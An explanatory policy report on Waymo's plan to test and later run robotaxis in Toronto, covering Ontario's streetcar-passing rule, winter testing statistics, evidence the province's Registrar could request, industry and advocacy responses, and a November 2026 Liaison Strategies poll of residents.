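Toronto has more than 80 kilometres of streetcar lines, and on most of them the streetcars share lanes with other traffic. Under section 166 of the Highway Traffic Act, a driver who comes up behind a streetcar stopped near the middle of the road for passengers may not pass it, or come within two metres of the doors in use, until the passengers are aboard or safely at the side of the street. The rule does not apply where the city has designated a safety zone, such as a boarding island. Drivers also may not pass a streetcar on its left, except on a one-way street.

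San Francisco is Waymo's best preparation for Toronto's streetcars, since it has streetcars and light rail in mixed traffic. But California lets drivers pass a stopped streetcar at up to 10 mph at an intersection with a traffic light if it is safe, and Ontario has no such exception. A Waymo that drove as it does in San Francisco could break the law at many of Toronto's busiest stops. Waymo can easily program the right rule, but the car must also detect open doors and passengers running from the sidewalk, and wait long enough.

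The school-bus failures are a good reason to test carefully how Waymo's cars behave around streetcars. If a car stopped behind a streetcar and then drove on too soon, as some did with school buses, it would pass the open doors as people stepped into its lane. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars make this mistake with streetcars, and the company's published crash categories don't separate streetcar encounters from others.

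A car that stops safely can also cause more disruption in Toronto than elsewhere. A bus can often steer around a stalled robotaxi, but a streetcar can't leave its rails, so one Waymo waiting for remote assistance could hold up a whole line. In winter, snowbanks force cars to stop closer to the tracks. Waymo therefore needs to program its cars to clear the tracks before stopping whenever they safely can.

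### Cyclists and roadworks

Waymo's advantage over human drivers in crashes with cyclists should partly carry over to Toronto, though some cyclist behaviour there will be unfamiliar. A bicycle wheel can drop into the groove beside a streetcar rail, so cyclists often turn sharply to cross the tracks at a safe angle. When snow fills a bike lane, they may ride in the middle of the traffic lane instead.

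Roadworks are a bigger worry because Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. The problem is different on Toronto's city streets. In 2023, for example, the city closed part of Queen Street for several years of subway construction and diverted streetcars onto nearby roads. A map can show a long closure like that, but not cones that a crew set out in the slush that morning.

### What could testing in Toronto show by 2028?

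Waymo can test in Toronto for two full winters, 2026–27 and 2027–28, before it carries the public. Opening early in 2028 would cut the second short. Its cars arrived in time for the first winter, though it may spend part of that winter mapping. Testing through the second depends on Ontario replacing the pilot regulation that ends in October 2027. In Denver, Waymo opened after testing through only one winter, which was mild.

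Supervised testing is very good for checking things that happen often. If the cars correctly handled 3,000 stopped streetcars in a row, their failure rate would probably be no higher than one in 1,000 (with 95% confidence), by the same rule of thumb used for crash-free distances. But if 100 cars each met 20 stopped streetcars a day, that rate would still mean two illegal passes a day, so Waymo would need many more encounters before it opened a large service.

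Testing can show much less about injury crashes in snow. If Waymo ran 50 cars for 150 kilometres each on all 40 snowy days of a winter, they would cover 300,000 kilometres. Human drivers would have about 0.7 injury crashes over that distance, at the rate in Waymo's American benchmark. A system no safer than those drivers would have a 48% chance of finishing the winter without an injury crash. If bad weather doubled the human rate, the chance would still be 23%.

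The safety driver makes the results harder to interpret, because braking in time can prevent a crash that would have revealed a fault. Waymo can simulate what the car would have done without the intervention, but the simulation is only as accurate as its assumptions about tire grip and how other people would react. Waslander still considers simulation promising for rare winter events, because developers cannot wait for each one to happen on a real street.

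To judge readiness for winter, the Registrar could ask Waymo for several kinds of evidence:

- the distance driven on snow, slush and ice, counted separately, with every occasion when a person took over
- a comparison of the grip the software predicted with the grip the car then experienced
- the number of stopped streetcars the cars met and the number they passed illegally
- the places where cars stopped in bad weather and how long they stayed there
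- the full driverless results from Denver's winter, including the hours when the service was paused

University researchers could check a sample of this evidence without seeing all of Waymo's software. WinTOR, which has six faculty members and 30 researchers, would be an obvious group to ask first.

Ontario also doesn't have to decide about every kind of weather at once. In the European Union, weather limits are part of the official approval of an automated driving system, according to TNW. In California, Waymo got state approval for wider operating conditions in November 2025 and then asked a second regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The Registrar could allow driverless tests on dry roads first and, even if those tests go well, require a new application before the cars drive in snow. Waymo could then begin driverless testing in Toronto before answering every question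 about winter driving.

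## How have Canada's autonomous-vehicle industry group and others responded?

AUVSI Maple Canada, the country's new industry group for autonomous vehicles, has welcomed Waymo to Toronto, and so have groups close to the technology industry. Technologists for Democracy, a group of tech workers and advocates, wants governments to pause the plan and consult residents. In a November 2026 poll, most Torontonians supported tests with a person at the wheel, but opponents of paid driverless rides outnumbered supporters by 15 percentage points.

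None of these groups has a formal role in Ontario's approvals. Their arguments matter most to cabinet, which has to decide what will replace the pilot regulation in 2027.

### AUVSI Maple Canada

The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI) is a non-profit that began in the United States in 1972 as the National Association of Remotely Piloted Vehicles. It now includes more than 400 organizations and 7,000 professionals, and covers military and civilian drones and robots as well as cars and trucks. *Autonomous vehicle group AUVSI looks to make big changes to Canadian industry* (Vorano, 2026) reports that the Maple Canada chapter started in July 2026 and works from an innovation centre in Hamilton, Ontario.

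By August, two municipal governments had joined the chapter, the City of Vaughan, just north of Toronto, and the Niagara region. The chapter wants municipalities to work through it to agree on common rules. In Ontario, such rules could cover kerbs and ride licences, but not testing, which the province approves.

The chapter's president, Zeeshan Qadri, is global marketing manager at Litens Automotive Partnership, a car-parts company, and co-chairs the e-mobility council of Canada's Automotive Parts Manufacturers' Association. Qadri wants to map the country's supply chain for automated vehicles and find the gaps in it. The chapter's aims include policy advocacy "to support the growth of the sector", so Qadri speaks as an industry advocate rather than a safety assessor.

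Waymo's arrival would help that industry less than it might seem, because the company's cars come from foreign carmakers and Element's announced role is to look after them, not build them. Qadri does not expect Canada to become "big on autonomous systems in the next five years", but thinks it could match the United States and China in perhaps ten years if government and industry start investing now.

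In October, Qadri told Vorano that Waymo had lowered a city's accident rate "wherever they launched". Qadri said the cars' performance would have been a concern three or four years ago. Vorano writes in the article's subheading that the company "will have to convince governments on safety". The warning is fair, because Waymo's failures with school buses and closed freeway lanes all date from 2025 and 2026.

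### Did accidents fall wherever Waymo launched?

Waymo's published studies do not support Qadri's claim as worded, because they compare Waymo's own cars with human drivers and do not measure citywide crash rates. For example, Waymo estimates that it has prevented 841 injury crashes, but that figure is not a measured drop in any city's total.

Waymo's fleet is probably too small to have a visible effect on a whole city's injury crash total. If robotaxis did 2% of a city's driving, replaced human driving mile for mile, and had 82% fewer injury crashes, the city's injury crashes would fall by about 1.6% (0.02 × 0.82). In a city with 3,000 injury crashes a year, that is about 49 fewer. The total would change by more than that through chance alone in about half of all years.

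The crash rate per mile could also fall while the number of crashes rose. If the robotaxis added 2% to the city's driving without replacing any of it, injury crashes would rise by about 0.4%. The rate per mile would still fall by about 1.6%, even though people in the city would be no safer.

To test Qadri's claim properly, researchers would need to compare crash trends in cities that got Waymo with trends in similar cities that did not, and account for other changes, such as new speed limits. The effect would be hard to detect until robotaxis did much more of the driving. Qadri's "wherever" may also be too strong, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's early crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

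A narrower version of the claim is well supported. In each of the five areas in its crash data, Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than it would expect of human drivers. This version is also more useful to Ontario, because the Registrar has to judge whether Waymo's cars are safe to test, not whether they will improve Toronto's crash statistics.

### The case for moving quickly

Build Canada's Toronto chapter welcomed Waymo's announcement. The policy group, which technology entrepreneurs founded in 2025, had already published a memo urging the city to become an early adopter of self-driving cars, as McLauchlan reports. In 2025, before Waymo's plan was public, the University of Toronto's Centre for Automated and Transformative Technologies also encouraged a city committee to support "continued and expanded" testing, together with community engagement and research. The centre studies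 automated vehicles, so it would benefit from having more of them nearby, but its request is modest and compatible with strict conditions.

The best reason to move quickly is that human drivers are hurting people in the meantime. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, told Forster that automated driving was a concern but added, "I'm terrified about human driving."

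By a rough estimate, a six-month delay in putting 200 Waymo cars on Toronto's roads would mean about 16 more injury crashes. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 10 million miles a year. At the American rates, human drivers would have about 39 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo would have about 7. The estimate assumes that the rides would replace human driving and that Waymo's safety record would hold up in Toronto.

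Both conditions are uncertain. Some riders would otherwise have taken the subway, and Waymo has not yet run a public driverless service through a full winter. Jason Millar, a robotics researcher at the University of Ottawa, told Forster that it made sense for the industry to start in California, partly because of the mild climate. The estimate still suggests that waiting has a downside, but with a fleet this size, the downside of waiting a few months is small enough that a good reason could justify it.

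McLauchlan reports that the Chamber of Progress, an American technology-industry policy group, pointed to the jobs and growth that self-driving technology could bring. The group's funders have included Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo. In a study commissioned by the group, the consultancies Steer and Fourth Economy estimated that automated vehicles could support 52,000 high-tech jobs in Britain by 2050 (Moran, 2026, *Autonomous vehicle deployment could boost UK economy, says US trade group*).

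Such a figure is little help in judging whether a city gains jobs overall unless the researchers subtract the driving jobs that disappear. It also has no bearing on the Registrar's decision about testing. Cabinet can weigh economic benefits when it writes the next rule, and it would be sensible to ask for a Canadian estimate that counts losses as well as gains.

### The case for a pause

Technologists for Democracy started its campaign in April 2026, six months before Waymo's announcement, with an open letter and a petition to the Ministry. The petition's slogan is "Say No to Waymo", but on 16 October the group asked only for a pause in the rollout while officials consult residents. It has no obvious commercial stake in the outcome.

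In *Tell Doug Ford*, Khasir (2026) sets out the group's objections over privacy, jobs, public transit, congestion and the lack of a public say. Khasir also mentions reports of Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin and of shutdowns during blackouts and heavy rain, and wants Ontarians to get "a fair assessment of driverless taxis".

The privacy objection is that American technology companies share data with American law enforcement, which could put Canadians' data at risk. The objection is strongest for pedestrians, because Waymo's cars can record them without their agreeing to its terms of service. Ontario could partly address this concern by limiting how long Waymo keeps street footage and requiring the company to report police requests for data. The pilot regulation has no such rules, but the Registrar might be able to make them conditions of approval, and cabinet could include them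 in the next regulation.

#### Drivers' jobs

Khasir expects Waymo to outcompete local Uber, Lyft and taxi drivers. The work that remains could go to engineers in California, and to data labellers and support staff in low-wage countries. The jobs Element has promised in Toronto would offset some of the losses, but a driver who still owes money on a car cannot count on getting one.

This is a serious argument for phasing the service in slowly. The Registrar cannot refuse a test on this ground, so drivers would have to take the argument to cabinet, which could limit the number of cars in a new pilot. Cabinet could also require remote assistance staff to work in Ontario, as the heavy-truck pilot already does for remote overseers. That would keep some of the work in the province, though far fewer people would do it.

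Technologists for Democracy is a group of technology workers, so its petition doesn't show what drivers would accept. Some drivers might prefer compensation or retraining to a ban, and taxi owners who paid for their licences may want different things from people who drive for Uber a few evenings a week.

#### Transit and congestion

Khasir argues that people with money to spare will take Waymo instead of the subway, and that the cars will make traffic worse by driving long distances empty. Alex Ferworn, a computer science professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, also raised concerns about empty cars with CTV News, asking, "Do they just circle?"

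How much traffic Waymo adds depends on how its riders would otherwise have travelled. For example, a car might drive 4 kilometres empty for every 6-kilometre trip. If the rider would have taken an Uber, traffic may change little, because Uber drivers also travel empty between fares. If the rider would have driven, the trip adds 4 kilometres of traffic. If the rider would have taken the subway, it adds all 10. Ontario could require Waymo to report its empty distance and to ask a sample of riders how they would have travelled without it, which would settle most of this argument within a few months of opening.

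McGrath thinks more cars would not solve any of Toronto's problems, but calls this point irrelevant to the current Ontario government, which successfully argued in court that putting more cars on the road was its policy. Complaints from motorists could carry more weight with the government. Waymo's cars drive more cautiously than most people, and McGrath expects drivers stuck behind them to complain to the premier. The province may therefore hear about congestion from these drivers before it listens to people who want better transit.

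#### Could Ontario grant a pause?

Ontario could consult residents at any time, but stopping the tests during the consultation would be harder. Wanting to consult residents is not one of the grounds on which the Registrar can revoke an approval. Cabinet could amend the regulation to suspend testing, or Waymo could agree to stop, but neither seems likely while the cars have people at the wheel.

The request for consultation is reasonable and easier to meet, because Ontario needs a new rule anyway and the Ministry normally publishes proposals for comment. The consultation would be most useful if the Ministry released its evaluation of the first pilot beforehand, so that residents could comment on actual results. Supervised testing could continue in the meantime.

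### What did Torontonians tell Liaison Strategies?

Liaison Strategies, a Canadian polling firm, surveyed 1,000 Toronto residents on 14 and 15 November 2026. It called random landline and mobile numbers and used a recorded voice to ask the questions. It weighted the answers by age, gender and region to match the 2021 census. The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, 19 times out of 20 (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*).

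The table combines results from Wilson's article and Casaletto's (2026) *Most Torontonians back Waymo testing, new poll shows*. Both articles paraphrase the questions, so the exact wording may have differed slightly.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should Waymo be able to test on city streets with a human driver? | 64% support |
| Should it be able to offer paid rides with no human driver? | 36% support, 51% oppose |
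| What should happen next? | 35% keep testing with a driver and no public driverless rides; 30% try driverless rides in selected areas; 18% end testing; 11% allow an ongoing paid service |
| Which would you choose if both rides cost $20 and arrived together? | 71% a car with a driver, 15% Waymo |
| And if Waymo cost $5 less? | 59% a car with a driver, 27% Waymo |
| How would driverless cars affect people walking or cycling? | 45% more dangerous, 19% safer |
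| What is your biggest concern? | 24% snow and ice, 22% the safety of pedestrians and cyclists (the two most common answers) |

Since 64% of respondents supported supervised tests and 51% opposed paid driverless rides, at least 15% did both. These positions are compatible, because a person can want Waymo to collect evidence without having decided that the evidence will be good enough. Ontario's rules treat the two activities separately for much the same reason.

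The two poll questions also differ in that one is about a test and the other is about a business, so some of the opposition may be to Waymo charging fares or replacing drivers rather than to cars without a driver. Neither news report mentions a question about driverless tests without paying passengers, which Waymo needs permission for next. The poll is therefore better evidence of public opinion on the service Waymo wants to open in 2028 than on its next application.

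The answers about what should happen next are probably the most useful to a government. While 41% would allow at least some public driverless rides, slightly more than the 36% who supported paid ones, 53% would allow none for now. But only 18% want to end testing, so most of the opposition could soften if the tests went well. At present, more people strongly oppose paid driverless rides (30%) than strongly support them (13%).

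#### How much weight can the poll bear?

Opponents lead supporters by well over the margin of error, which is about 6 points for the gap between two answers in a sample of this size. The majority opposition reported in Casaletto's headline is less certain, because the true share of opponents could be anywhere from 48% to 54%.

Support for paid driverless rides also differed widely by age, at 47% among people aged 18 to 34 and 22% among those 65 and older. David Valentin, who runs Liaison, noted that support was below a majority even among the youngest adults. That is true of the sample, but if the group had about 300 respondents, its margin of error would be nearly 6 points, so a narrow majority of young Torontonians could be in favour.

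According to *Toronto* (2026), Liaison Strategies' own report on an earlier poll, the firm ranked first for accuracy in the 2025 Ontario election. That is some reason to trust its sampling, but less reason to trust the answers about ride choices, because voters know what voting is like and few Torontonians have ever taken a robotaxi. Even if the answers are accurate, Waymo could fill its cars with the 15% who would choose it at the same price, so a busy service would not prove that public opinion in the city had changed.

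Doubts like Toronto's are also fairly common elsewhere. In the United States, 71% of adults say they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Such doubts can persist after robotaxis arrive. Between February and May 2026, University of Southern California researchers surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo already operates. Most remained sceptical of the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently used such a service (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

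In a 2021 survey of 2,549 residents of the Toronto and Hamilton area, people were less willing to use automated vehicles than in 2016 or 2018 and less optimistic about their effect on safety and traffic, according to the City of Toronto. They increasingly expected governments to monitor and respond to the technology rather than promote it. Publishing the results of Waymo's tests, including the failures, would be a good way for Ontario to meet that expectation.
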